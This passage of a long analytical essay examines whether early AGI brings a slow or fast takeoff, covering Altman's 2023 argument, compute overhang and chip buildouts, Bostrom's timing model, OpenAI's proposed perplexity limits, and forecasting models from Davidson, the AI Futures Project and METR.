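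The lab also has to allow for the chance that hurrying won't gain the three months. If the chance of success is 50%, a later month has to be worth more than four of today's for hurrying to be worthwhile. If it is 20%, the expected gain only equals the loss, even if a later month is worth ten of today's, as guessed.

Some of the work has to happen before takeoff, because conceptual research often proceeds one result at a time and new researchers need training. By one estimate from around the time of Altman's essay, the number of people working on technical AI safety was growing by 28% a year. At that rate, six more months before takeoff would mean about 13% more researchers when it starts, so more research would also get done in each month of takeoff.

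The trade also assumes that takeoff hasn't started. In early 2023 one writer, who tentatively agreed with Altman that short timelines with a slow takeoff are safest, argued that takeoff was already under way. Language models were already good enough for useful experiments on deception, the writer argued, so anyone who wanted a slow takeoff should want to slow down right away. This argument is more persuasive in late 2026, now that AI is noticeably speeding up AI research. If the valuable months have already begun, there is nothing to gain by hurrying towards them, and Altman's own reasoning favors making them last.

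### Whether a lab can make takeoff slower

A common objection is that nobody can simply choose a slow takeoff, because takeoff speed depends mostly on how the technology works. A company can fairly easily make AGI come sooner, but it may have little influence over the takeoff that follows.

A defender of acceleration replied that a lab only has to improve the odds in the worlds where its choices matter, and imagined two equally likely worlds. In one, takeoff is fast whatever anyone does and alignment is hard, so acceleration lowers humanity's chance of survival from 1% to 0%. In the other, unused computing power matters a great deal and alignment is merely tricky, so acceleration raises the chance from 5% to 50%. Averaged over both worlds, acceleration raises the chance of survival from 3% to 25%.

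The reasoning is valid, but the result depends almost entirely on the jump from 5% to 50%, which the defender made up. Suppose instead that acceleration lowers the chance of survival from 30% to 10% in the first world, because researchers needed the time, and raises it from 40% to 50% in the second. The average then falls from 35% to 30%. So the objection doesn't refute Altman, but a defender of hurrying needs some evidence about how much it slows takeoff and how much preparation time it takes away.

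Another objection is that very short timelines might leave the largest overhang of unused computing power. If AGI needs a $1 billion training run, and some company or government could afford a $100 billion one, it could scale up a hundredfold almost at once. If AGI arrives only when training runs already cost $50 billion, the same budget allows just a doubling.

Altman's sentence doesn't distinguish between pausing AGI research and continuing it over a longer period, and his defenders seem to have had a pause in mind. If researchers stopped working on AGI for ten years while chips kept improving, they might then be able to run it on a small cluster. That is a reason not to pause, which a later section examines. It doesn't show that ten years of continuous research would end in a faster takeoff than two years would, because the researchers would be using the better chips all along.

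### The dispute over chips

The room for a sudden increase in spending has shrunk since 2023, partly because of Altman. Stratechery's *An Interview with OpenAI CEO Sam Altman About DevDay* describes a series of 2025 announcements about a massive AI buildout, with partners including Nvidia, AMD, Samsung and Oracle. But someone worried about large stocks of computing power would not obviously want to build more.

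Obsolete's *Sam Altman's Chip Ambitions Undercut OpenAI's Safety Strategy* made this objection in 2024, when Altman was reportedly seeking up to $7 trillion for chip manufacturing. Obsolete later added that OpenAI had secured up to $1.5 trillion in computing deals in 2025. Some readers concluded that the overhang argument had been a rationalisation for what Altman wanted to do anyway.

Altman's defenders replied that chips are dangerous when they pile up without anyone learning from them. If developers use each new batch right away to train and run AI, they argued, they find problems at every step. One commenter who worked on AI chips contrasted this with a world in which nobody invests in AI for 20 years while computing becomes 256 times cheaper. Computing power that costs $7 trillion today would then cost about $27 billion, and somebody could buy all of it at once. The commenter also thought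 chips designed for today's models might not be able to run a very different kind of AI.

Steady use gives developers experience, but they can still reassign chips that are in use. A company that found a much better algorithm could take chips away from its customers and run the new system on them the same day. Specialised chips give some protection if the new system is very different, though a factory that makes one kind of chip can usually switch to another.

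A critic of the chip plan offered two thought experiments. If everyone on Earth hibernated for 20 years and then carried on where they had stopped, AGI would come 20 years later and takeoff would be no faster. If instead the next century of scientific, economic and technical progress happened overnight, AGI would arrive very early with an extremely fast takeoff. So the effect of speeding up progress depends on which kind of progress speeds up. To keep takeoff slow, people should avoid speeding up whatever is holding AI back. According to the overhang argument, chips are a large part of that, so it is strange for its supporters to build chip factories. The critics seem to have the stronger case.

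### Moving quickly and pausing late

Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, gives advice that sounds much like Altman's: "swift to harbor, slow to berth". His main reason for moving quickly, unlike Altman's, is that about 170,000 people die every day and superintelligence might cure most of what kills them.

Bostrom assumes that people alive today have 40 years left on average, and that a successful superintelligence would raise this to about 1,400 by keeping everyone's risk of death at that of a healthy 20-year-old. If the only choice were to launch superintelligence now or never, launching it would increase life expectancy as long as the chance that it killed everyone was below 97%. This calculation leaves out the option of waiting, people's aversion to risk, and everyone not yet born, so Bostrom doesn't conclude that a 97% risk would be acceptable.

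The next model allows for waiting. Safety work lowers the risk each year, but people die in the meantime. The best time to launch is

t = (1/r) × ln[p(m₀ + r) / (m₀ − m₁)]

where p is the risk of catastrophe today, r is the continuous rate at which that risk falls, m₀ is the present death rate (1/40 a year), and m₁ is the death rate after a successful launch (1/1,400 a year). If the formula gives a negative number, the best choice is to launch at once. It gives these waiting times:

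| Yearly fall in the risk | Wait if the risk starts at 20% | Wait if the risk starts at 50% |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | None | None |
| 10% | 8 months | 9.4 years |
| 50% | 2.6 years | 3.9 years |
| 90% | 1.3 years | 1.7 years |

The reductions are proportional, so a 10% reduction lowers a 20% risk to 18%. If safety work is very slow, waiting achieves too little to justify the deaths that occur meanwhile, and if it is very fast, the work is soon finished. When the risk is around 20%, waiting is worthwhile as long as another year lowers it by about two percentage points.

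In this model, AGI is ready to launch and safety work always progresses at the same rate. Bostrom then divides the time into a period before AGI is available and a possible pause before it is widely deployed. He expects moderate safety progress in the first period. Once researchers can study the real system and use it to help them, he expects very rapid progress for weeks or months, then fairly fast progress for about another year before it slows again.

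With these assumptions, the best plan is often to pause for a few months or years once AGI is available. If the decision-maker can also change how soon AGI arrives, speeding it up is best in many versions of the model, partly because the period of rapid safety progress then starts sooner.

Bostrom's equations express the third step of the argument for Altman's corner. They are not independent evidence for that step, because Bostrom assumes that safety work will go fastest just after AGI becomes available. The assumption is plausible, but without it the same equations give a different answer.

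Bostrom also doesn't argue that early arrival makes takeoff slow. The slowness in his plan comes from a deliberate pause, and he thinks the date when AGI becomes possible may be hard to change much. He lists overhang only as one way a pause could go wrong, and says his analysis doesn't support any particular policy by itself.

Bostrom's plan depends on someone being able to pause at the right moment. The leading developer could spend its lead on safety work, but Bostrom notes that nobody knows who is ahead and that any lead is only a few months. A year-long pause would therefore need competitors to cooperate. If they didn't, a developer could move quickly, as he advises, and then be unable to pause.

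The other large limitation is that Bostrom counts only the interests of people who already exist. In a note introducing *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, he explains that he had also planned to analyse timing from the standpoint of minimising existential risk, but left this out because of length. Including future generations could change the answer completely. In Bostrom's model, about 2.5% of the people alive today die during a year's delay, but if that delay reduced the risk of extinction by even one percentage point, it might save a vast number of future lives.

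The Swedish mathematician Olle Haggstrom considers the paper an argument for AI accelerationism, a position he finds abhorrent in present circumstances. Another critic expected people to quote the harbor slogan and forget the assumptions behind it. Bostrom replied that he doesn't think ethics is only about existing people's interests, but that it is still worth knowing what follows from considering only those interests. That seems a fair defence of the paper, though the slogan will probably reach more people than the defence will.

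### OpenAI's position since 2023

Even in 2023, Altman considered measures beyond early arrival to keep takeoff slow. *Planning for AGI and beyond* suggested that labs might need to slow down at critical moments and agree to limit how fast they increased the computing power used for new models. Later that year, Altman, Greg Brockman (OpenAI's president) and Ilya Sutskever (then its chief scientist) suggested that leading labs might agree on a maximum yearly rate of improvement in AI.

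By 2025 Altman was saying that takeoff looked faster than he had once thought. He repeated this in New Delhi in February 2026, at an event alongside the India AI Impact Summit, according to Tech Newsday's *Sam Altman says world "not prepared" as AGI feels close* (2026). The Decoder's *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman warns "the world is not prepared"* quotes him as expecting "a faster takeoff than I originally thought", which he called "stressful and anxiety-inducing". He said this was because OpenAI's internal models were speeding up its research so much that AGI felt "pretty close", with superintelligence not far behind.

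If Altman is right, AGI will come early and takeoff will be fast, which is the top right corner of the table. This doesn't prove that hurrying failed to slow takeoff, because takeoff might have been even faster if AGI had come later. But the 2023 argument was that early AGI was worth accepting because it would bring a slow takeoff, and Altman, its best-known supporter, now expects a fast one.

OpenAI's latest proposals would slow takeoff by agreement. In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, OpenAI's chief scientist Pachocki (2026) suggests measuring progress by perplexity, which is lower the better a model predicts text. He wants labs to agree on a level that none of them will go below until they reach a concrete safety milestone, such as a successor to today's methods of monitoring a model by reading its written reasoning. He expects new transformative abilities soon, along with models that are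 harder to audit. Kanchwala, in *OpenAI Calls For Common AI Safety Limits*, reports that Pachocki also warned that AI-driven research could bring rapid breakthroughs in training as early as 2027.

Eight days later, on 30 November 2026, Altman and Brockman published OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*. They propose "evolving limits" on how much smarter than people superintelligence becomes, and want labs to demonstrate sufficient safeguards before passing each threshold. Faisal (2026) reports in *OpenAI Calls for Shared Limits on Superintelligence to Keep Humans in Control* that the limits could loosen as safety techniques improve and people become more capable. Altman and Brockman argue that people might be unable to control even a perfectly aligned AI if it were vastly beyond their understanding, and they would rather never build superintelligence than give up that control.

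A limit that labs can loosen whenever they feel more confident might not restrain anyone. In *People must remain in control of the future*, a commentary on the proposal, Downes (2026) goes too far in calling it a fancy way of saying that there are no limits. Pachocki's version would be harder to evade because it ties a number to a specific achievement.

Choosing the number is difficult because models read text in pieces called tokens, and labs divide text up differently. Davidmanheim (2026) points out in *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but* that Anthropic uses many more tokens per word than OpenAI, which lowers its perplexity (a measure of prediction error) per token. Suppose two models predict a passage equally well, each with a total error of 70 units, but one divides the passage into 100 tokens and the other into 140. Their errors per token are 0.7 and 0.5, so the second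 looks much closer to any limit. Labs could largely fix this by measuring error per character.

It would be harder to stop labs from gaming the measure. In *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026) note that somebody could build an extremely capable model that never used the letter Z. Such a model would presumably be bad at predicting ordinary text, so it could stay within the limit while being as dangerous as a model that exceeded it. They still think a simple freeze on perplexity for a few months would be good, though not as good as other ways of slowing AI down. Pachocki himself acknowledges that perplexity doesn't measure advances made after a model's initial training.

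If labs hold their models at a fixed level while the number of chips keeps growing, as OpenAI plans, they build up spare computing power, the kind of overhang Altman warned about in 2023. Raising the limit in small, frequent steps would use up that computing power gradually, whereas after one long halt labs would have several years' worth of new chips to use at once.

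## How shared assumptions tie the two forecasts together

Altman's 2023 argument depended on early AGI coming with a slow takeoff. The main models that forecast both tend to pair early AGI with a fast takeoff instead, because a single assumption, such as how hard AGI is to train, helps determine both when AGI arrives and how long the takeoff lasts. Other assumptions in the same models link early AGI to a slower takeoff, so the overall correlation depends largely on which assumptions the forecaster is least sure about.

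### Davidson's compute-based model

Davidson's 2023 report for Open Philanthropy is the clearest example. Its dates are now outdated because chips and algorithms have both improved faster than Davidson expected, but later forecasters kept much of its structure.

Davidson assumed that some amount of computing power would have been enough to train AGI with the methods of 2020. His median estimate of this amount, called the training requirement, was 10^36 arithmetic operations. Because better algorithms make each operation more effective, a training run's effective compute is its number of operations multiplied by the improvement in algorithms since 2020. AGI becomes possible when the effective compute of the largest run reaches the training requirement.

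The other important quantity is the effort gap, which is how much more effective compute AGI needs than AI that could readily do 20% of cognitive tasks. Davidson's best guess was four powers of ten (a factor of 10,000), though he thought anything from one to eight was possible. He had little evidence to go on. GPT-3's training run was about 300 times bigger than GPT-2's, and Davidson guessed that two more increases of that size might cross the gap, which would make it about five powers of ten. Comparisons of brain size and intelligence suggested only about two.

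Davidson expected effective compute to grow by about half an order of magnitude a year without help from AI, so crossing the gap would take eight years. A more careful simulation with extra bottlenecks gave 12 years. Letting AI automate research and the wider economy along the way cut this to about five years. For example, if AI does half the tasks in a research project, people can concentrate on the rest, which at least doubles the project's output. Davidson thought output could rise as much as eightfold if plentiful AI labour partly made up for scarce human labour.

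He then ran the model 10,000 times with different settings, and the median takeoff came out at about three years.

### An easier AGI or a narrower gap

Suppose AGI needs only 100 times as much effective compute as the largest training run so far, and today's AI can't yet do 20% of cognitive tasks. The compute gap between AI that can do 20% of those tasks and AGI must then be smaller than a factor of 100. So if AGI needs little more compute, the gap must be small, which makes takeoff fast.

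A low requirement also means AI developers cross the gap faster. In 2023 the largest training run used a tiny share of the world's AI chips, so a developer could scale up quickly just by using a larger share. Davidson guessed that the share could triple every year until it reached a limit. If AGI is hard to train, developers will have made most of that increase before takeoff begins, and chip designs may also be approaching physical limits.

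To see how much this mattered, Davidson ran the model again with a median requirement of 10^31 operations:

| Result | Median requirement 10^36 | Median requirement 10^31 |
|---|---|---|
| Median date of full automation | 2043 | 2034 |
| Median takeoff, all cognitive tasks | 2.9 years | 1.7 years |
| Median takeoff, AI research tasks only | 4.3 years | 3.7 years |
| Takeoff in the fastest tenth of runs, AI research tasks only | Up to 1.6 years | Up to 1.7 years |

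So AGI comes nine years earlier and takeoff is about 40% shorter. But even within one model, the strength of the correlation depends on how takeoff is defined. The link is much weaker if takeoff means going from automating 20% of AI *research* tasks to automating 100%. The median takeoff time then falls by only 14%, and the fastest takeoffs don't get any faster.

Narrowing the gap while leaving the requirement alone shortens takeoff but delays AGI, because AI good enough to help with research arrives later and people have to do more of the work unaided. This is the same causal argument that Christiano makes. In *What a compute-centric framework says about AI takeoff speeds*, Davidson says that shortening takeoff by two years in this way delays AGI by three years.

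A made-up example shows both effects. In it, effective compute is 10^28 today and rises by one power of ten a year until it reaches 10^31. After that it rises by half a power of ten a year, because developers can no longer claim a larger share of the world's chips. Inside the gap, help from AI doubles whichever rate applies.

| Requirement | Gap | Takeoff starts | AGI arrives | Length of takeoff |
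|---|---|---|---|---|
| 31 | 2 | Year 1 | Year 2 | 1 year |
| 34 | 2 | Year 5 | Year 7 | 2 years |
| 34 | 4 | Year 2 | Year 5.5 | 3.5 years |

In the middle row, the gap runs from 32 to 34. Getting from 28 to 31 takes three years and getting from 31 to 32 takes two more, so takeoff starts in year 5. AI help then raises the rate from 0.5 to 1 power of ten a year, so the last two powers of ten take two years.

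With the gap held at 2, lowering the requirement from 34 to 31 brings AGI forward by five years and halves the length of takeoff. With the requirement held at 34, narrowing the gap from 4 to 2 shortens takeoff by a year and a half but delays AGI by the same amount.

That last exchange is one for one only because AI help doubles the rate. If AI help multiplies the rate by s, work that takes one year inside the gap would take s years outside it, so each year cut from takeoff delays AGI by s − 1 years. In Davidson's simulations, AI help made crossing the gap about 2.5 times faster. Each year cut from takeoff should therefore delay AGI by a year and a half, which matches the three-year delay he reports for a takeoff two years shorter.

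Early AGI should suggest a fast takeoff to a forecaster who is mainly unsure about the requirement, but a slow one to a forecaster who is confident about the requirement and unsure about the gap. Most people are unsure about both. Davidson found that takeoff speed depended most on the requirement and second most on the gap, so in his runs, AGI that was easy to build usually came with a fast takeoff.

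The opposite tendency matters more for very late dates. Davidson concluded that avoiding AGI until 2060 would probably take both a high requirement and a narrow gap. With a wide gap, AI would become useful decades before AGI, attract investment, speed up research and bring AGI forward. Worlds where AGI comes very late therefore disproportionately have narrow gaps. This gives some support to the combination of long timelines and fast takeoff, even in a model that doesn't assume AGI needs a missing insight. A takeoff of more than ten years was also hard to produce, because it needed a requirement of at least about 10^38.

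Growth rates are a third shared assumption. If every rate in the example doubled, every date and duration in the table would halve. Davidson conservatively assumed that the efficiency of algorithms for training AGI would double every two and a half years, and said that a faster rate would bring AGI two to five years closer and speed up takeoff. The AI Futures Project reports that newer data on chips and algorithms move the model's median date for AGI from 2040 to the late 2020s or early 2030s.

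### What Davidson put in by hand

The ceiling on the gap follows from simple arithmetic, but some of the correlation in the model's results comes from links Davidson built into it. He linked high requirements to wide gaps, because anything that makes AGI unusually expensive, such as having to train it on tasks that take months, might not make simpler AI equally expensive. He linked low requirements to fast growth in investment, because it is easier to multiply spending that starts small. Both links are sensible guesses, but Davidson thought he had probably made such links too strong.

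The gap is also little more than a guess. A reviewer of the draft, whose comments appear in *Takeoff speed report, reviewer questions*, thought some of the evidence for it was of the wrong kind. The gap is supposed to measure the distance between the easiest and hardest valuable tasks for AI, and the computing power needed to take a program from beginner to champion at Go has little to do with that. The reviewer also argued that several of Davidson's estimates were only minimums, so Davidson should have relied on the largest of them instead of something like an average.

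If the reviewer is right, the gap is wider than Davidson thought, so takeoff would be slower and, for any given requirement, AGI would come sooner. The reviewer considered this relationship so counter-intuitive that Davidson should point it out wherever it came up. But the reviewer also thought there was a good chance that some new algorithmic trick would lead to AGI within the decade. In that case AGI would also come early, but takeoff would be fast.

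The same reviewer asked for two calculations, one showing what happens when a single setting changes and the others stay fixed, and one showing how each setting correlates with the results across all the runs. This is a good request because the two can give opposite answers. In the example, changing only the gap links early AGI with a slow takeoff, while a set of runs with widely varying requirements would link it with a fast one.

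### Fixing today's position instead of the requirement

The ceiling on the gap applies only if AI can't yet do 20% of cognitive tasks. That assumption was safe in 2023, when Davidson estimated that AI could readily automate less than 1%. It is much less safe in late 2026, at least for AI research. Once takeoff has started, the relationship between the gap and the date of AGI changes.

METR's simplified model covers only AI research, and it starts from an estimate that in January 2026 AI could do between a quarter and a half of the tasks involved. That share then rises along an S-shaped curve as effective compute grows. A more stretched-out curve corresponds to a larger gap in Davidson's model. Going from 50% to 73% automation takes between 4.5 and 67 times as much effective compute. On the same curve, going from 20% to 99% would take between about 8,000 and 80 billion times as much, so Davidson's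 factor of 10,000 is near the bottom of the range.

METR found that stretching the curve is one of the two changes that most delay 99% automation. In Davidson's model, widening the gap makes AGI come sooner, because Davidson fixed the requirement for AGI and a wider gap therefore means that takeoff starts earlier. METR instead fixed how much AI can do today, so a wider gap pushes 99% automation further away.

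In the example above, suppose takeoff starts now, at 28. A gap of 2 puts AGI at 30, one year away. A gap of 4 puts it at 32, two and a half years away. The larger gap makes takeoff slower and AGI later, even though the growth rates and the help from AI are the same.

METR's choice seems better for a forecaster today, because companies can at least roughly measure how much of their research AI does, while nobody can measure what AGI will need until somebody builds it. The measurements aren't good, though. METR calls its settings "basically educated guesses", taken from other models and asking around.

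### The correlation in the AI Futures Model

The December 2025 version of the AI Futures Project's model also links early AGI to fast takeoff. The ratio of each doubling time to the one before, b, fell below the *AI 2027* value of about 0.7 in 17% of all runs, but in 35% of runs in which a superhuman coder (a more demanding version of the Automated Coder) arrived in 2027.

So early arrival roughly doubles the chance of a very strong feedback loop. By the same arithmetic, learning that the loop is that strong would roughly double the chance of a superhuman coder in 2027. The correlation is real but loose, since 65% of the early runs still had a weaker loop than the one in *AI 2027*. It also links early arrival to b, which leaves out growth in chips, and not directly to the length of takeoff.

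The forecasters give two causes for the link between timelines and takeoff speed. First, some settings make automation more powerful both before and after AI takes over all the coding. This follows from the model's structure and is only as reliable as that structure. Second, the forecasters set the model to correlate how fast AI's coding improves with how fast its research taste improves. This correlation is an assumption, and anyone who rejects it should expect a weaker link.

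It is reasonable to assume that if AI is closer than expected to human level at either coding or research taste, it is probably closer at the other too. Brendan Halstead, who joined the forecasts in 2026, applied this reasoning in the August update from the AI Futures Project. Early results from one evaluation suggested that a leading model had matched human experts' research taste on tasks with checkable answers, and Halstead took this as a reason to expect the Automated Coder sooner as well. But the two skills could also arrive at different times, because coding is easy to check and practise, while nobody knows whether a research direction was good until much later.

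Kokotajlo doubts the sign of the correlation because of a possibility this model leaves out. He suspects that if AGI arrives late, a vast stock of chips will already be available. In this model and in Davidson's, chips never pile up while researchers lack a key idea. More computing power moves AI steadily closer to the next milestone, so a late milestone is one that needed all those chips. Davidson says explicitly that AGI in his framework comes from improving and scaling up existing methods, not from a new paradigm. Because both models rule out Kokotajlo's scenario by assumption, they can't count as independent evidence against it.

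Davidson tried to correct for this outside the model. He gave about a 6% chance to a jump worth more than ten years of progress around the human range, and mostly because of such jumps, he raised his probability of a takeoff lasting under a year by about ten percentage points. Kokotajlo trusts the AI Futures Model less on takeoff than on timelines.

### Slower growth after about 2030

Late arrival also goes with slow takeoff in the AI Futures Model for a reason unrelated to the difficulty of AI research. The forecasters expect chips and staff to grow more slowly in later years, because investment, energy, chip production and the supply of researchers all have limits.

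METR's simplified version indicates the size of this effect. Computing power grows 2.6-fold a year until 2029, then slows to 2-fold in 2030 and gradually to 1.25-fold by 2058. The number of human researchers doubles every year until 2029 and grows by 10% a year after that. Over a four-year takeoff at the early rates, computing power would grow about 46-fold and the number of researchers 16-fold. Over the four years from 2040, computing power would grow about 8-fold and the number of researchers by less than 50%.

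A commenter on *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025) found this effect by accident. The December 2025 model used METR's time horizons, which measure the length of coding task that AI can complete, to estimate when coding would be automated. The commenter changed a setting for how much easier each doubling of the time horizon is than the last. The setting was supposed to affect only the period before full coding automation, but changing it lengthened the takeoff afterwards from 2.7 years to more than four.

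One of the model's developers guessed that the setting slowed takeoff only by making it start later, and tested this by delaying the Automated Coder to about 2040 in different ways:

| What the developer changed | Automated Coder | Superintelligence | Takeoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each doubling of the time horizon gets easier by less | January 2040 | March 2044 | 4 years 2 months |
| Doublings start out slower | December 2039 | February 2044 | 4 years 2 months |
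| Full automation needs a much longer time horizon (with smaller changes to the other two settings) | August 2040 | November 2044 | 4 years 3 months |

The takeoffs are almost identical, but the developer soon noticed that this didn't prove slower chip growth was responsible. All three settings change one number, the effective compute needed for an Automated Coder. Raising that number also makes AI take over coding more gradually, which could slow takeoff by itself. The developer thought chips probably mattered more but hadn't checked.

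That number plays much the same role as Davidson's training requirement, and forecasters know very little about it. METR points out that the setting the commenter changed can move the arrival of the Automated Coder from 2028 to 2049. Varying it widely therefore makes late arrival go with slow takeoff, even if the takeoff settings stay the same.

The forecast of slower growth is itself an assumption. In August 2026 Halstead noted that nobody had updated the projections since December, and had come to expect more spending on AI than they implied. The projections also leave out AI that speeds up the design and production of chips. If AI did that during a takeoff in 2040, the supply of chips might grow faster than it does now, and the late takeoff would lose much of its disadvantage. Davidson's model includes this feedback, while the AI Futures Project's forecasters adjust the results themselves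 to allow for it.

### How the forecasts moved in practice

New versions of the AI Futures Project's model have moved its forecasts of timelines and takeoff speed together only some of the time, which suggests that shared assumptions are not all that matters.

Between *AI 2027* and the December 2025 model, the estimated date of full coding automation moved three to five years later and the median takeoff forecast got slower. The two changes had different main causes, even though together they look like an effect of the correlation. The date moved largely because the forecasters had overestimated how much AI would speed up research before it automated coding. The takeoff forecast slowed mainly because they used a new method to estimate the feedback loop after that automation.

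The AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) then brought the dates forward again. Kokotajlo's median for the Automated Coder moved from late 2029 to mid-2028, and Lifland's from early 2032 to mid-2030. Time horizons had kept growing quickly with new models, so both forecasters cut their estimates of the current doubling time from 5.5 months to between 4 and 4.5. Kokotajlo also made minor changes that sped up his forecast takeoff slightly.

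In August the two forecasts moved in opposite directions. Timelines got slightly shorter, but very fast takeoffs became less likely because the forecasters accounted for the time needed to retrain models. They also began to base the date of the Automated Coder partly on AI companies' revenue and on uplift, which is how much AI speeds up the companies' programmers. The date now depends less on the time-horizon setting that had moved it by two decades.

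Halstead also adjusted the length of takeoff by hand. A random upper limit, which could be as low as two years, allows for AI that speeds up chip production, and a six-month minimum in a quarter of the runs allows for unknown bottlenecks. Both changes should weaken the correlation if long takeoffs are more common in runs where AGI comes late and very short ones are more common in runs where it comes early.

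## What the record of AI progress says

People who expected a gradual takeoff thought AI would be widely useful and lucrative well before AGI, while people who expected a sudden one thought there would be little warning. So far the first group has been right about this. AI has also improved faster than most forecasters expected, which supports short timelines. The record is much weaker evidence about takeoff speed, because a fast takeoff can also begin with several years of smooth progress.

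### Revenue before AGI

*Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* (Todd, 2026) adds up the revenue of the leading AI companies, leaving out Google's Gemini. The total grew 3.2-fold in 2024 and 4.7-fold in 2025, and in early 2026 it was growing 8-fold a year. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, was bringing in over $2.5 billion a year within nine months of its release, according to the AI Futures Project. Eightfold growth is three doublings a year, while Erdil's long-timelines calculation, which started from chip sales, assumed about one doubling a year, slowing down later.

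This is good evidence against a sudden takeoff from today's methods, since the prediction that AI would look commercially unimpressive until takeoff has already proved wrong. It isn't evidence against Byrnes's version, in which AGI doesn't come from language models, so a sudden takeoff is possible however much money they make. It is also consistent with both a slow takeoff and the early years of a fast one.

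The apparent acceleration in revenue is weaker evidence than the growth itself. Todd points out that OpenAI had been growing 3- to 4-fold a year and Anthropic 10-fold, so their combined growth speeds up as Anthropic's share rises, even if neither company accelerates. If OpenAI starts with 90% of the combined revenue and grows 3.5-fold a year, while Anthropic starts with 10% and grows 10-fold, the total grows 4.2-fold in the first year, 5.1-fold in the second and 6.6-fold in the third.

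By November revenue growth seemed to be slowing. *Paul Christiano* (Patel, 2026), an interview by the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, discusses why this was happening when AI progress had apparently doubled in speed. Narayanan would presumably answer that customers take time to adopt new abilities. But the same pattern would appear early in a fast takeoff if AI's abilities were getting further ahead of what anyone had managed to sell.

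### Speeding up programmers

METR ran a randomised trial in early 2025 with 16 experienced open-source developers, who worked on 246 tasks in projects they knew well. METR randomly chose which tasks they could use AI on. The developers took 19% longer when they could use AI, but afterwards believed it had made them about 20% faster.

METR (2026) reported in February that newer models probably did speed developers up. Its estimates of the speedup ranged from 1.04 to 1.2 times. METR thought these were too low because developers who found AI very useful were less willing to join a study that would sometimes forbid them to use it, so the trial increasingly missed them.

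Anthropic's staff reported far larger gains. In internal surveys, their estimate of how much AI sped up their coding rose from 1.25 times to 4 times in the seven months to April 2026. METR (2026) had criticised the staff survey in Anthropic's February risk report for its sample size, framing and coarse questions, and noted that people answer such surveys with poor calibration. In the 2025 trial, for example, the developers were wrong even about whether AI helped. Kokotajlo's own estimate in August was 2 times.

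If staff always exaggerated by the same factor, the surveys would still show rapid growth. But they might exaggerate more as AI becomes more impressive, and nobody has measured whether they do.

Coding is also only one input to research. *My picture of the present in AI* estimates that making engineering 1.6 times faster makes AI progress only 1.15 to 1.2 times faster. More code doesn't necessarily lead to more discoveries either. A commenter on a post by METR's Thomas Kwa said that people can now test more product ideas but find good ones about as often as before.

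These figures favour short timelines over long ones, though less strongly than the survey numbers suggest. They can't show what will happen once AI also chooses the experiments, and most of the disagreement about takeoff speed is about that stage.

### How reality compares with *AI 2027*

*AI 2027* is unusually easy to check because it gives dates and numbers for a scenario with early AGI and a takeoff of about a year. In April 2026 the AI Futures Project, which published the scenario, estimated that events were moving about 65% as fast as in the scenario. In August it estimated the pace at roughly 70 to 90%, depending on which measures it counted and how it combined them. At 75% of the scenario's pace, the Automated Coder would arrive in mid-2027.

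They graded their own work but did report misses. AI was speeding up research less than it did at that point in the scenario, partly because they had since lowered their estimate of the speed-up at the scenario's start. They also saw no sign of China merging its AI projects, which happens by mid-2026 in the scenario.

Ajeya Cotra's forecasts give a second check. In January 2026, Cotra named five tasks that AI would probably manage by the end of the year and five that it probably wouldn't. By August, according to Planned Obsolescence (2026), mathematics was well ahead of the forecasts, games were a bit ahead, and video and logistics were roughly on track. Overall, AI was reaching milestones 30 to 50% faster than Cotra had expected, though it was still far from being able to organise a wedding for 100 guests. Cotra also cautions that tasks with a clear definition of success are both the easiest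 to forecast and easier for AI.

Both comparisons are evidence against AGI being decades away. They are only weak evidence about takeoff speed, because progress in *AI 2027* becomes fast only after the Automated Coder, which hadn't arrived when the comparisons were made. Someone who expected the Automated Coder in 2027 and superintelligence six years later could have written almost the same opening chapters.

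### The olympiad forecasts

In their 2021 exchange, Yudkowsky and Christiano looked for a disagreement that would be settled before AGI. They found one about the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest in which school students attempt six very hard problems. Christiano gave an 8% chance that AI would reach gold-medal standard by 2025, and 4% that it would solve the hardest problem. Yudkowsky gave at least 16% for gold.

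AI reached gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad in 2025 but failed on problem 6, usually the hardest. In 2026 several systems got perfect scores. Yudkowsky had the better forecast on the medal, having given it at least twice the probability that Christiano did. Someone who had thought the two equally reliable should now think Yudkowsky about twice as likely as Christiano to be the better forecaster of this kind of thing. Christiano's forecast about the hardest problem was right, but it would have been wrong if it had extended one more year.

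This is modest evidence about AI in general and weaker evidence about takeoff. Christiano underestimated how fast AI would improve at mathematics, which favors short timelines, but that doesn't show that the improvement came without warning. Patel (2026), in *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development*, lists the steps: models that could barely solve any high-school competition problems in 2024, olympiad gold in 2025, open research problems earlier in 2026, and then a Millennium Prize problem solved in 88 hours. Anyone watching could see each step before the next. But AI went from school problems to some of the hardest in the world in only about two years, so takeoff in this one field was both visible and fast.

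### METR's measurements inside Anthropic

The most direct evidence on AI speeding up AI research came in November 2026. The equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff had spent 11 weeks at Anthropic between August and October, interviewing about 15 employees and examining internal data on benchmark scores, training compute, staffing and AI use.

METR's main measure was Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), scores since October 2025 had grown 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable analyses gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9. Including models from all developers gave an estimate of 1.4. METR thought the gap might exist because Anthropic's earlier scores were too low, or because its models are less tuned to benchmarks than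 other companies' models.

METR guessed that AI caused about 80% of the current acceleration, though other factors had probably mattered more in late 2025. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) adds that METR was confident that faster growth in training compute didn't explain the acceleration and saw no obvious bottleneck that would prevent more of it over the next year.

Progress at 1.9 times the old rate is an increase of 0.9, and 80% of that is about 0.7, so AI's help alone would make progress about 1.7 times as fast. If the 1.4 figure is right, AI's help alone would make progress only 1.3 times as fast.

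Outsiders can't check much of this. METR discloses in its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, saying that it could help other AI developers. The measurements also cover well-specified tasks, where AI is at its best. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that catastrophic risk from the July models was low, but thought they might already have crossed the company's early warning threshold for automated research.

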